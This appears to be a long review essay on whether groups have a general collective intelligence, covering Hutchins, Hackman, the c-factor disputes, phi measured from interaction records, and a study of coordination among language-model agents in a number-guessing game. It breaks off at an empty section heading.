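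Hutchins also recorded an emergency in which a ship's gyrocompass failed as the ship was entering harbour. The gyrocompass had let the sailors read bearings directly from true north. Without it, they could only measure the angle between a landmark and the ship's bow, so for every bearing someone had to add the ship's magnetic heading and two corrections. The team made mistakes as it tried various ways of sharing the arithmetic, then settled into an efficient division of labour that nobody had planned.

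This is good evidence that a team can reorganise itself when its environment changes, and a researcher who tested the team on an ordinary day would have missed it. She would also have missed a good deal by giving the sailors puzzles to solve without their charts, because Hutchins found that a person can have very different abilities with a tool than without one.

But Hutchins observed only one team in one emergency, so he could not say whether other teams would have adapted faster, or whether this team would have coped as well with another kind of failure. A researcher could find out by making the compass fail for twenty teams in a simulator, which would be a designed task.

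### What a fixed problem leaves out

In *Beyond collective intelligence*, Galesic, Barkoczi and colleagues (2023) extend the argument from teams to organisations and whole societies. They propose studying "collective adaptation", meaning how three things change one another over time: the ways people combine others' opinions with their own, the network of who hears from whom, and the problems they face. They think researchers lose several kinds of information when they score a group on one fixed problem.

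A group's success depends partly on the problem. Groups with many connections between members tend to do better when a problem has one clearly best solution, because a good answer spreads quickly. If there are many tempting but mediocre solutions, groups with fewer connections tend to do better, because their members keep exploring for longer. The best group size also depends on the problem. Small groups can beat large ones at a series of choices between fixed options, while large groups are usually better at estimating quantities.

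The score also leaves out the group's history. A country with a strong central government will respond to a pandemic differently from one with strong local governments, because each starts from the institutions it already has. Groups that have adapted to stable conditions often fail after a sudden change. Two groups with equal scores today may therefore have very different prospects.

Finally, a group may be dealing with several problems at once. An outside observer who judges it only by the problem she considers most important may conclude that it is stuck, when it is doing tolerably well on several others. Galesic and colleagues give the example of societies that continue environmentally damaging practices partly because changing them would threaten stability and people's security.

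They also doubt that scores on many tasks reflect one underlying ability. Practices that were unrelated at first could come to support one another over time, and groups that had developed them would then do well on many tasks. Thomson's objection to Spearman was similar, but here the correlations between tasks come from the groups' histories.

The claims about networks and group size are well supported, but much of the support comes from simulations and from experiments in which researchers chose the problem. The claim that groups balance several problems is harder to test, because an observer who decides afterwards what else the group was trying to do can make almost any failure look reasonable. She would have to name the other problems in advance and check how the group did on them. Galesic and colleagues ask for models that make numerical predictions, which would help. They also cite Woolley's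 later work with Pranav Gupta for the view that understanding how groups adapt is more important than improving their performance on any one task, so the two sides are closer here than they may appear.

### Is group performance specific to the situation?

If the right behaviour depends on the situation, there may be no reason to expect a group that does well in one situation to do well in another. Rowe and colleagues say this was the majority view until recently. On this view, a team that writes excellent intelligence reports may be poor at drafting a strategy or solving a hard equation.

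J. Richard Hackman, a psychologist who studied work teams for decades, was one of the main supporters of observing groups at their own work. In *A Normative Model of Work Team Effectiveness* (1983), he reviewed research on what makes groups perform well. He found that results for one type of task often failed to hold for another, and that the links researchers did find were mostly weak or depended heavily on the task and setting. In *From causes to conditions in group research* (2012), he argued that cause-and-effect models are of limited use in studying groups.

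Marcus Credé, a psychologist at Iowa State University, thinks groups are too complex for one general factor to predict how well they will do, because leadership, communication and decision-making skills all matter (Hunt, 2017, *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork*). *The Task Space* warns about broad categories of task. Solving a crossword and solving an algebraic equation both mean finding a correct answer, but they differ in other ways that could affect how a group does. A battery with one task from each category may therefore cover a narrower range of tasks than it seems to.

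Hackman's later evidence includes airline crews. In *Why Teams Don't Work* (1998), he reports that 73 percent of the accidents in a US safety board's database happened on a crew's first day of flying together. Airlines constantly change their crews, so many flights take place on a crew's first day, which makes this figure less striking. Stronger evidence comes from a comparison in which tired crews who had flown together did better than rested crews who hadn't. Pilots' performance thus seems to depend partly on whom they have worked with before, which a test of a newly formed group can't measure.

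Rowe and colleagues point out that psychologists once thought the same about individuals. Until the early 1980s, many believed that a test could predict performance in one job or company but not in another. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter then argued that much of this variation came from small samples. Suppose a test correlates with job performance at exactly 0.3 everywhere. In studies of 40 workers each, 95 percent of the observed correlations will fall between about 0 and 0.56, so the test will seem to work in some companies and fail in others.

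Rowe and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.65 between general intelligence and performance across jobs. That estimate includes large statistical corrections. Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers had overcorrected, and put the figure at 0.31. Even the lower figure suggests that one ability helps people in many jobs. The same may not be true of groups, because a person takes the same brain to every job but a group that moves to new work may get a new leader, new tools and a new division of labour.

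Hackman's 1983 review is also weaker evidence against a *c* factor than it seems. He found that the causes of good performance vary from task to task, but the same groups could still do best across tasks. Perhaps large groups are better at brainstorming and small ones at reaching agreement, while well-run groups are good at both. As Woolley notes in a chapter for the OECD, traditional team researchers usually study what helps a team do one particular task well, so their results provide little evidence about whether the same groups do well at others.

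### The testers' reply

Researchers who favour designed tasks can reply that natural activity seldom has a correct answer to score against. Observers can check a navigation team's calculated position against the real one, but most work is harder to judge. In *You Can't Make a Team Be Great*, Hackman considers teams of intelligence analysts. Such a team may deliver its report as agreed, but its clients may not find it useful, and two observers could reasonably disagree about whether the team did well.

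Groups at work also face different problems with different resources, which makes them hard to compare. Hackman's 1998 chapter describes this difficulty, although he doubted that groups have a general ability. Popular management books reported that Xerox plants with work teams were 30 percent more productive than conventional plants. Hackman trusted such figures but not the conclusion that teams were the cause, because the plants also differed in their technology, labour markets and senior managers. When a company introduces teams, managers also look closely at the work and fix old inefficiencies, which can raise productivity whether or not the teams help.

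A team with the best results in its company this year has probably been lucky as well as able, so its results are likely to be closer to average next year. Galesic and colleagues mention this effect, regression to the mean, as one reason successful teams get worse. An observer who studies only the most successful teams may therefore mistake some of their habits for the cause of their success.

Hackman thought random assignment would solve the problem of unequal conditions, but he doubted that many managers with work to get done would allow it. If one did, he added, her workplace would be so unusual that the results might not apply elsewhere. Researchers can therefore rarely have both control and a natural setting.

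Laboratories also may not make groups look worse than they are. In experiments, nominal groups, whose members work separately and have their results pooled, usually do better than groups whose members interact. Hackman wondered whether the laboratory was too restrictive and whether groups would show their real advantages in organisations. He and his colleagues then studied 33 groups at work, including athletic teams, prison guards and airline crews, and he judged only about four of them effective. The study was not a controlled comparison with laboratory groups, but it gave him little reason to think natural settings bring out the best in most teams.

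### The points in dispute

The two sides disagree on four questions, one of which is whether groups have a general ability. Woolley and colleagues expect groups that do well on one task to do well on most others, while Hackman and Credé expect the ranking of groups to change with the task.

Test scores may not predict how a group performs at its own work. Even if scores on a battery of tests share a general factor, a surgical team could do well on every test and still fail to change its routine when a patient's heart stops.

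The two sides also disagree about whether records of a team's work can replace tests. A researcher who can recognise good teamwork in a transcript doesn't have to interrupt the team with puzzles. But if she has to find out which teams succeeded before she can recognise it, she still needs a fair measure of success, and a designed task may be the easiest way to get one.

Laboratory groups nearly always attempt a task, because their members have agreed to take part. A group at its own work can ignore a researcher's task, and the researcher may count that as a failure to work together. Someone who agrees with Galesic and colleagues would first ask what else the group was doing, because ignoring a task can be intelligent, as when surgeons ignore a puzzle during an emergency.

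## Whether interaction records can replace a test

A test battery takes people away from their work, and some groups can't or won't take one. In *Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction*, Engel and Malone (2017) suggested measuring a group from its interaction record (a log of who said or did what, and when) instead. They call intelligence tests "interventional" because people have to do things they would not otherwise have done, and their own measure "observational" because a researcher can calculate it from what people are doing anyway. Both had worked on group test batteries. They hoped the new measure would predict a group's performance long before the group finished its work.

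The measure is integrated information, or phi, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues developed to measure consciousness. Researchers still argue about whether it does. Phi interested Engel and Malone because it is high only if the members of a group do different things and what each one does depends on the others. They compare the hundreds of small firms that each built a few cars by hand in the early twentieth century, largely independently of one another, with a single large car company. In the large company, engineering, manufacturing and sales do different work, but a late design delays manufacturing and sales. Organisation theorists have long thought that productive groups combine specialised work with coordination, so it was reasonable to expect groups with higher phi to perform better.

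### How to calculate phi

Phi is the amount by which a whole group's past predicts its future, less what the parts predict separately. For a conversation among four people, the calculation goes like this:

1. The researcher divides the recording into short steps and gives each person a 1 if she is speaking in that step and a 0 if she isn't. The four digits together are the state of the group.
2. She chooses a delay, such as two seconds.
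3. She calculates how much the group's state at one moment reveals about its state two seconds later. This is the mutual information, *I*, which is the reduction in uncertainty about one thing from learning another. The unit is the bit, and learning the result of a fair coin flip removes one bit of uncertainty.
4. She splits the group into two parts, *A* and *B*, calculates how much each part's state reveals about its own later state, and subtracts both amounts.
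5. She does this for all seven ways of splitting four people in two, and keeps the result for the two parts that are most independent of each other. A group that is really two pairs ignoring each other will therefore get a low score.

If *X* is the whole group, the formula is

phi = *I*(*X* before; *X* after) − *I*(*A* before; *A* after) − *I*(*B* before; *B* after).

The arithmetic is easy for a group of two, because there is only one way to split it. Suppose Ines and Tom each flip a coin and show 0 or 1. In a second round, they each show a number again, but follow a rule to choose it. They repeat the two rounds many times, with new coin flips each time. The table gives the results in bits for five rules.

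| Rule for the second round | Whole pair | Ines alone | Tom alone | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each copies the other's first number | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Each repeats their own first number | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both flip again | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tom copies Ines, and Ines flips again | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ines shows 1 if the first numbers differed and 0 if they matched, and Tom flips again | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

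If Ines and Tom copy each other's first numbers, anyone who knows both first numbers knows both second numbers, so the first pair gives 2 bits of information about the second. Ines's first number gives no information about her second, which depends on Tom's coin. The same is true of Tom, so phi is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2. If each repeats their own number instead, the first pair still gives 2 bits, but each person's first number gives 1 bit about their own second number, so phi is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

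Phi does not show whether a group is competent. The numbers in this example are random, and Ines and Tom score 2 bits by copying them from each other. They would score no higher if every number were the right answer to a claim. A competent group can also have a low phi. If Ines and Tom each worked through their own files and settled every claim correctly, phi would be 0 because neither one's activity would depend on the other's.

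The last two rows of the table come from Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*. They describe three systems that all have a phi of 1 bit but behave very differently. In one, information moves from one member to the other. In another, the outcome depends on how the two members' numbers compare, and neither number alone gives any clue to it. A manager would probably regard passing on a message and combining two clues as different skills, but phi is the same for both.

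Phi can also depend on how the researcher samples the behaviour. Suppose Ines and Tom flip coins only once and then keep copying each other. If Ines starts with 1 and Tom with 0, both alternate from then on. The pair has only two states, and each predicts the next, so the whole carries 1 bit. But each person's own last number now also predicts their next one, which accounts for 1 bit each. Phi is therefore 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, although the two are following the same rule that scored 2 bits before. Mediano and colleagues attribute negative values to redundancy. When several members carry the same information, the formula subtracts it more than once.

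Phi also has several versions. *Measuring Integrated Information* (2018) used simulations to compare candidate measures with similar theoretical properties and found that they could behave very differently, even on simple systems. Two researchers using different versions might therefore rank the same teams differently from the same recordings.

### Work groups, Wikipedia editors and the internet

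Engel and Malone calculated phi for three sets of data.

| Group | Activity recorded | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 laboratory groups of four | Speaking or sending a chat message | *c* score | *r* = 0.40 face to face, 0.35 online |
| Editors of 999 Wikipedia articles | Making an edit | Quality rating of the article | Kendall's tau = 0.07, 0.11 and 0.13 over 30, 60 and 90 days |
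| Computers using one internet link, 2008 to 2014 | Sending data | Date | Phi rose over time |

The laboratory groups had already taken a test battery for the 2014 study of face-to-face and online teams. For the face-to-face groups, Engel and Malone tried a range of delays and used the one that gave the highest average phi. This delay was about two seconds, roughly the time it takes to hear a remark and respond to it. For the online groups, they counted each chat message as one step.

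In the journal version of the paper, Engel and Malone (2018) pooled the two kinds of group and reported a correlation of 0.37 between phi and *c*, which fell to 0.29 when they left out one group with extreme scores. Both correlations were statistically significant, but the published significance levels correspond to a small sample of about 61 groups, which would put the true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6.

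How much a group communicates is much simpler to measure than phi, and it correlated with *c* at least as strongly. In the 2014 study, its correlation was 0.52 face to face and 0.47 online. Phi's correlations are lower, though with so few groups the difference could be chance. Engel and Malone acknowledge that other measures might predict as well as phi and be easier to compute, but they left the comparison for later research. Until someone makes that comparison, there is little reason to prefer phi to counting messages.

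The calculation also assumes that a group's habits stay the same throughout the recording, which Engel and Malone did not test. The assumption would fail for a meeting with distinct phases, like the claims team's discussion of the flooded house.

The Wikipedia data are closer to what an observational measure is meant for, because nobody had set the editors a task. Wikipedia's volunteers rate articles from C through B, Good Article and A to Featured Article. Engel and Malone looked at the 30, 60 and 90 days before an article reached a new rating, and treated everyone who edited it in that time as a group. Kendall's tau between article quality and phi was 0.13, where 1 would mean that better articles always had higher phi and 0 would mean no relationship. At 0.13, the better of two articles has the higher phi in fewer than six pairs out of ten.

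Better articles also had more editors. In the 60 days before promotion, Featured Articles had 26 on average and C articles had 9. When Engel and Malone controlled for the number of editors and the number of edits each one made, quality was still related to phi, but phi did not rise steadily with quality. Groups working on A articles had clearly higher phi than those working on C articles, the lowest grade on this scale, but groups working on Featured Articles, the highest grade, did not differ significantly from the C groups.

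Large groups also caused a technical problem. The number of ways to split a group in two roughly doubles with each new member, so for Wikipedia Engel and Malone used another version of phi, which treats every editor as a separate part. In about a fifth of cases, the software returned no value, a negative value, or a value higher than the number of editors. In those cases, they removed the 5 percent of editors whose activity varied least and ran the software again, repeating this until the value was acceptable. They treated a negative phi as an error because the original theory rules it out. But on Mediano and colleagues' account, some of the negative values may have been correct for editors who were all active at the same times.

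The internet data don't measure performance, since there is no score for how well the internet is doing. Engel and Malone took one minute of traffic on each of 12 dates and sampled 100 computers at a time, because the calculation often became unstable at around 200 computers. That limit matters for Moltbook, which has far more active agents. But records can be available for groups that can't take a test. *Finding continuity and discontinuity in fish schools via integrated information theory*, for example, applies phi to schools of fish, coding each fish's state as 0 or 1.

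### Movements in a rescue game

A researcher who knows what a group is trying to do can choose a more specific measure than phi. Nguyen and colleagues did this in their search-and-rescue game for silent teams of medics and engineers. Each player could see only five squares in any direction. Engineers had to clear rubble before medics could reach some victims. The most serious cases needed both roles side by side and were available only for the first three minutes. Each team practised for five minutes, then played the five-minute mission that the researchers analysed.

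They calculated three measures from the players' movements:

- *Exploration diversity* is how much the areas that individual players visited differed.
- *Movement specialisation* is high if medics and engineers search equally thoroughly but in different places. It is the similarity of the two roles' coverage, from 0 to 1, multiplied by the share of visited squares that only one role entered. If both roles search equally thoroughly and 30 of the 100 squares they visit overlap, the result is 1 × 0.7 = 0.7.
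- *Proximity adaptation* is how much the average distance between medics and engineers changed once the most serious cases were no longer available.

Only specialisation had a significant linear relationship with the team's score (*r* = 0.38). With 34 teams, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.64. A moderate amount of proximity adaptation may have been best, but the statistical evidence was marginal.

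Specialisation also correlated at 0.46 with what Nguyen and colleagues call collective intelligence, which correlated at 0.46 with the team's score. They conclude that specialisation improves performance mainly by fostering collective intelligence. But they calculated collective intelligence from the same five minutes of play rather than from a test battery, using how far players travelled, how much time they spent on actions specific to their role, and the share of possible tasks they completed. A team that completes more rescues will tend to have both a higher collective intelligence score and more points, so the correlation between the two is partly a result of how collective intelligence was calculated.

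The link between specialisation and points doesn't have this problem, and it is fair evidence that a record of movements can contain information about performance. But the researchers had to know how the game worked to choose specialisation as the measure. If every rescue had needed a medic and an engineer side by side, teams with high specialisation would probably have done badly.

### Groups of language-model agents

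Christoph Riedl, who led the large 2021 analysis of human groups, applied information measures to AI agents in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025). Groups of ten agents played a guessing game. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know the group's size. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

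The game is hard because agents that all reason the same way will fail. If the target is 137 and all ten agents pick 13, the total is 130. If they all move up to 14, the total is 140, and they can go back and forth indefinitely. To succeed, they have to pick different numbers, for example seven picking 14 and three picking 13.

Riedl ran 600 groups using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, 200 under each of three sets of instructions. The first set explained only the game and a search strategy. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

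One of Riedl's measures resembles phi. It is how well the group's current error predicts its next error, minus how well each agent's guess predicts that error. Another tests for synergy between pairs of agents. Riedl defines synergy as information that two agents' guesses provide only in combination, which is different from a group outperforming its best member. He did not try to show that ten agents play better than one.

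He compared the measures with results from shuffled data, since shuffling would remove any coordination between agents. Across all the groups, both measures were higher than in the shuffled data under every set of instructions. The evidence was much weaker for single groups. Only about 3.5 percent of groups passed a test on the measure that resembles phi, when 5 percent should pass by chance, and about 32 percent passed on the pairwise measure. These methods may therefore detect coordination somewhere in a large collection of groups without identifying which groups have it, and a replacement for a test has to distinguish between groups.

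The instructions changed how the agents coordinated. The guesses of three agents, taken together, helped predict the group's next error only when Riedl told the agents to consider the others. But the success rate did not differ significantly between the three sets of instructions. Neither synergy nor redundancy (agents' guesses carrying the same information) predicted success alone, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl interprets this to mean that agents need to work towards the same goal while making different contributions.

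Groups using Llama 3.1 8B, a small, weaker model from Meta, are a real case of integration without competence. They solved the game only 5.5 to 14 percent of the time, and most kept swinging between too high and too low. They still showed significant synergy overall on the pairwise measure, though results from the other tests were mixed.

Riedl also had to account for the link between performance and record length, which affects many interaction records. A group that solves the game stops playing, so the longest records come from the groups that did worst. Those groups have more time to develop patterns, which can make synergy look like a cause of failure. He therefore used only the first ten rounds to analyze success, and adjusted for the 23 percent of groups that finished sooner. An observer of human teams would face the same problem if good teams closed their cases quickly while others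 kept sending messages for months.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes calling a group's behaviour emergent only when the members' states carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. This would exclude Ines and Tom's random numbers, which have no bearing on any such outcome. But someone has to specify the outcome and measure it. This was easy in Riedl's game because he had set the target himself. He analysed the record of a designed task, so his study still relied on one.

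Riedl and Rosas also accept that their theory leaves several choices to the researcher, including what counts as a part, which outcome to use, what delay to allow and how to define redundancy. They recommend that researchers justify these choices and check whether the result holds under different ones.

### Checking a record against a test

Engel and Malone argue that phi can be used to predict performance because it correlates with *c*, and earlier research shows that *c* predicts how well groups do at other tasks. It doesn't follow that phi predicts this too. Phi's correlation with *c* was 0.37, and Rowe and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.26 between *c* and criterion tasks. Given those figures, the correlation between phi and a criterion task could mathematically be anything from −0.80 to 0.99. If phi is related to the criterion only through *c*, the expected correlation is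 0.37 × 0.26, or about 0.10. A researcher would need nearly 800 groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation that small.

When researchers validate a record-based measure against *c*, the weaknesses of the test carry over to the measure. The 2014 battery had no negotiation tasks, so a correlation with its scores is no evidence that phi reflects how a group handles conflicting interests. If *c* is a mixture of several abilities, phi may be related to only one of them, such as typing quickly together. And if *c* depends on how hard people tried during the test, phi may also only measure effort.

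Engel and Malone calculated phi from conversations that took place while the groups were doing the test battery. A good mood might have made a group both talk more and score higher. The study shows that a record of a test session is related to the test score, but it doesn't show that a record of ordinary work would be.

Using *c* as the standard can also make a good measure look worse than it is. Suppose a measure based on a claims team's messages predicts the team's results at work better than any test does. That measure would have to differ from *c*, and a researcher who judged it by its correlation with *c* would count the difference as error.

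The Wikipedia study avoids most of these problems because its quality ratings did not come from a test. But it covers only periods that ended in a new rating, so it lacks a comparison with editors who worked just as closely together but whose articles received no new rating. Editors may also coordinate more when preparing an article for review, in which case the approaching review would explain the high phi.

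A better check would use a measure fixed in advance and a later outcome from another source. An insurer with several hundred claims teams could assign claims to them at random and calculate phi from the messages each team sent in January, using a delay and coding scheme already chosen on other teams. Auditors who had seen neither the messages nor any test scores could then judge how well each team handled the claims it received from February to June. The teams would also take a test battery in January, so the insurer could compare phi with *c* as a predictor of the auditors' judgements. The comparison should include the number of messages, because the insurer would not need phi if it added nothing to that count.

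## Whether a group test measures one ability and predicts performance

An insurer that used *c* as the benchmark for phi would need to know what a *c* score measures and how well it predicts anything. Researchers have argued over both points since 2010. They mostly agree that groups that do well on one task tend to do somewhat better than average on others, but they disagree about why. Rowe and colleagues collected 171 correlations between pairs of tasks for their 2021 review, and 163 of them were positive.

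### Low effort and clever members

In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Credé and Howardson (2017) re-examined six samples, including those from the 2010 experiments. They concluded that the data did not support a general factor that explains much of how groups perform across a wide range of tasks. They also described two ways a factor could appear without any group ability causing it.

Low effort in a few groups could produce a convincing *c* factor by itself. Suppose 40 groups take five unrelated tasks, and four of them are bored and score two standard deviations lower than the rest on every task. The bored groups add 0.1 × 0.9 × 2² = 0.36 to the covariance of every pair of tasks, and they raise the variance of each task from 1 to 1.36. Any two tasks will then correlate at about 0.36 / 1.36 = 0.26, and the first factor will account for 41 percent of the variance. These figures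 are close to the 0.28 and 43 percent in the checkers experiment.

A general factor could also appear because groups are made of individuals who differ in ability. Suppose the members of a group divide up every task, work separately and add up their results. If individuals' scores on two tasks correlate at 0.3, the totals for groups of three randomly chosen people will also correlate at 0.3, because adding people increases the variance and the covariance in the same proportion. A set of tasks would therefore yield a general factor even for nominal groups, whose members never interact. Credé and Howardson ran similar simulations and found that the tasks had almost no remaining variance in common after accounting for members' own abilities.

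Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data supported neither explanation, and disputed the claim that the factor was too weakly related to some of the tasks. According to Janssens and colleagues, Woolley's team argued that the critics had misunderstood how the tasks were scored, and that the simulation relied on assumptions that did not fit most of the tasks the groups had done.

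The 2010 results give Woolley and her co-authors some support on effort, because members' motivation did not predict *c*, though a bored group may not admit to being bored. If three claims handlers are lazy about both puzzles and claims, their low score is informative, and Woolley counts effort as part of good collaboration anyway. But the score is misleading if they were only tired that afternoon. A tester could find out which explanation is right by giving the same groups a second battery a month later.

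The 2010 figures allow a rough check of whether group scores are just sums of individual scores. If they are, members' average intelligence should correlate with *c* about as well as one person's intelligence correlates with her own total on such a battery. Suppose an intelligence test is no better than a sixth task and correlates with each of the other five at 0.28. Its correlation with their total would then be 5 × 0.28 / √(5 + 20 × 0.28) = 0.43. Woolley and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 across 192 groups, and with that many groups the true figure is unlikely to be above 0.3. So members' intelligence, as those tests measured it, explains only a small part of *c* in those experiments.

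### When members' intelligence explains nearly everything

In *Smart groups of smart people*, Bates and Gupta (2016), psychologists at the University of Edinburgh, ran three studies in Britain and India with 106 groups in all. Like Woolley and colleagues, they found a single factor, but members' average IQ accounted for around 80 percent of the differences between groups, a correlation of about 0.9. The correlation in the 2010 experiments was 0.15, which corresponds to about 2 percent.

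The choice of tasks probably explains much of this gap. Bates and Gupta took many of their tasks from intelligence testing, such as filling in missing letters and solving matrix puzzles. One able person can find the answer to such a task, and the others need only agree. The 2010 battery included typing a shared text and planning a shopping trip, where having one very clever member helps less.

A later study shows that the correlation between individual and group scores depends on how similar the tests are. In *High-performing teams*, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) gave 85 Australian university students an individual intelligence test and then tested them in 29 groups. Members' average IQ correlated at 0.69 with the group's score on matrix puzzles, which were also part of the individual test, but at only 0.24 with the group's total score on the battery.

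Rowe, Hattie and Munro therefore recommend giving people the same kinds of test alone and in groups. Until researchers do this routinely, a low correlation between IQ and *c* could mean that groups have an ability of their own, or only that the two tests covered different skills. It would also be useful to include a nominal group, whose members work alone and have their answers pooled, because such a group can score very well on a matrix test without its members ever meeting. Rowe and colleagues describe work by Michal Kosinski and colleagues in which people who took a matrix test alone averaged an IQ of 122. When the researchers pooled the answers of 12 people and took the most common one for each puzzle, the score was equivalent to an IQ of 145.

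### Batteries that yield no single factor

Barlow and Dennis (2016), in *Not As Smart As We Think*, tested 86 groups whose members communicated by computer, and found no collective intelligence factor. The groups thought of ways to attract tourists to a town, chose two of four candidates for college admission, and planned a shopping trip. Scores on these three tasks were all negatively correlated with each other. Scores on a fourth task, in which groups tried to maximise the profits of a sweet manufacturer, were almost unrelated to scores on the others (correlations of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.15). Barlow and Dennis warned managers that online groups that do well on one type of task won't necessarily do well on another.

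Their data also show why the size of the first factor is a poor test of generality. The first factor accounted for 42 percent of the variance, almost the same as in 2010, but with only three tasks it must account for at least 33 percent. And when tasks correlate negatively, the first factor weights some positively and others negatively, so a group scores high by being good at one thing and bad at another, which is not general ability.

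This isn't strong evidence against *c* either, because, as Rowe and colleagues point out, there is little evidence that these tasks measure anything reliably. Engel and colleagues found a factor in online groups in 2014 with a much longer battery, so working online doesn't in itself prevent one from appearing.

In a further experiment, Barlow and Dennis gave some groups preparation for each task that reduced the need for coordination and left more of the work to individuals. In the 64 groups without this preparation, only one of the three correlations between tasks was positive. In the 65 groups that had it, all three were positive, the first factor accounted for 46 percent of the variance, and *c* correlated with members' average IQ at 0.34. The evidence is thin because there were only three tasks, but it fits the view that a general factor appears most easily when group performance is mainly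 the sum of individual work.

Valerie Graf-Drasch and colleagues compared earlier experiments and proposed a broader explanation in 2022. They found that groups show a single factor across well-structured tasks but not across ill-structured ones. *Digital Facilitation of Group Work to Gain Predictable Performance* (Gimpel, Lahmer and colleagues, 2023) explains this difference and also distinguishes tasks that are mostly production, which members can do separately, from tasks that are mostly coordination.

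| | Mostly production | Mostly coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Well-structured: an answer can be checked | Copying a text | Agreeing on a numerical estimate |
| Ill-structured: no single correct answer | Brainstorming | Judging a moral dilemma |

Gimpel and colleagues say that all the studies they know of that found a *c* factor used mostly tasks from the top left of this table. The checkers experiment fits this pattern in one respect, because brainstorming and moral judgements had the weakest correlations with *c* (0.38 and 0.42, against 0.80 for typing). If Graf-Drasch and colleagues are right, *c* applies to a narrower range of tasks than the "wide variety of tasks" in the original definition. A team's score would then be of little use in predicting how well it writes a strategy, though it would give some indication of how well it checks invoices.

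But ill-structured tasks are harder to score, and scoring errors reduce correlations. Suppose two abilities correlate at 0.4, and half the variance in each task's scores is error. The observed correlation will be 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Groups might therefore seem less consistent on ill-structured tasks than on others when they are not. A researcher could check for this by having several judges score each group's work and correcting the correlations for the judges' disagreements.

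In *Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence in Teams*, an early version of the Graf-Drasch analysis, Graf, Gimpel and Barlow combined 13 studies with 745 teams and reported an average correlation of about zero between task types. They found three separate factors, for generating ideas, resolving conflicts and executing tasks. These results are hard to reconcile with the raw data, because most of the same studies are in the 2021 review by Rowe and colleagues, in which 95 percent of the correlations were positive. Graf and colleagues adjusted the correlations statistically for whether teams met in person or online, so the near-zero average may be due in large part to their model.

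### Two factors, or three under one

To test the structure of group scores, Rowe, Hattie and Munro gave their 29 groups five tasks: two vocabulary tests, matrix puzzles, brainstorming, and questions about a short film. They preferred a model with two factors, which they called *cFluid* and *cCrystal*. *cFluid* covers quick reasoning about new problems. *cCrystal* covers accumulated knowledge, measured here only by the two vocabulary tests. Psychologists have long made the same distinction for individuals.

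The evidence for two factors over one is weak. Researchers usually want a score of at least 0.90 on a common index of fit, but the one-factor model scored 0.69 and the two-factor model 0.83, so neither describes the data well. If one factor were enough, adding a second would still improve the fit at least this much about 7 times in 100. Parallel analysis suggested three factors. The two vocabulary tests also unsurprisingly have something in common that matrix puzzles don't share. In individuals, a vocabulary factor like this is compatible with a general factor above it.

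Rowe and colleagues had already discussed the same 29 groups in their 2021 review, noting that all ten correlations between the tasks were positive and that the first factor accounted for 41 percent of the variance. The average correlation was 0.26, almost the same as in the checkers experiment. The scores therefore met the main statistical standards that Woolley and colleagues had set for a *c* factor, but they counted as evidence against one when the researchers compared models.

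Rowe, Hattie and Munro also found no significant support for the three things that had predicted *c* in 2010. With 29 groups this means less than it seems to, and the three results differ:

| | 2010: correlation with *c* | 2024: correlation with total score | 95 percent interval for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' average score on the Eyes test | 0.26 | 0.27 | −0.11 to 0.58 |
| Inequality of speaking turns | −0.41 | 0.19 | −0.19 to 0.52 |
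| Share of women | 0.23 | −0.17 | −0.50 to 0.21 |

The result for social sensitivity is nearly the same as before, and it is not statistically significant only because the sample is smaller. The other two results changed direction. The change for speaking turns is large and hard to explain by chance alone. It may be due to the tasks, since a group taking a vocabulary test has good reason to let the person with the largest vocabulary talk.

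Some of the researchers who support *c* now divide it into parts. In the preprint *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed 22 studies with 1,356 groups and found strong support for a hierarchical model with three factors: collective memory, attention and reasoning. The model fitted better than the alternatives they tried, especially for established groups, whose members had had time to learn how to work together. Riedl and colleagues' 2021 analysis had the same numbers of studies and groups, so this appears to be a reanalysis of the same data rather than a replication.

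It does narrow the dispute, because few people on either side now defend one undivided ability. But the three sets of parts are quite different: Graf and colleagues list ideas, conflict and execution; Rowe, Hattie and Munro list reasoning and knowledge; and Kommol and colleagues list memory, attention and reasoning. Factor analysis can only find abilities that the tasks in a battery draw on, so a battery without a vocabulary test cannot produce a vocabulary factor.

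### Who finds the factor

Rowe and colleagues found 19 independent samples from studies published or completed between 2010 and 2019. Woolley or her co-authors worked on 12 of them, and all 12 supported the *c* factor. Other researchers produced the remaining seven, and Rowe and colleagues judged that all seven partly or completely failed to reproduce it.

Such a clear split is worrying because researchers make many choices when they select tasks, score them and decide how many factors to keep. People who expect a factor may make choices that favour one, and critics may make choices that count against it. Riedl and colleagues' large 2021 analysis doesn't resolve the matter because, as Rowe, Hattie and Munro point out, it included only the team's own studies, about half of them published.

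But the seven failures are of different kinds. Every correlation between tasks was positive in five of the seven samples, namely Bates and Gupta's three studies, the groups that Barlow and Dennis had prepared, and the 29 Australian groups. Bates and Gupta even found a strong single factor, but they argued that it reflected members' intelligence. The positive correlations failed to appear only in the other two samples, which both used the same three-task battery. Independent researchers have therefore reproduced the pattern in the scores in five samples, covering 200 of their 350 groups, while rejecting Woolley and colleagues' explanation of it.

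Rowe and colleagues also considered a stricter test, based on the average share of variance in each task that the general factor explains. Across eight datasets the average was 30 percent, well below the 50 percent that some statisticians recommend. But the *g* factor for individual intelligence also explained only 30 percent in Rowe's own sample, so rejecting *c* for failing this test would mean rejecting *g* in that sample too.

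### What a *c* score predicts

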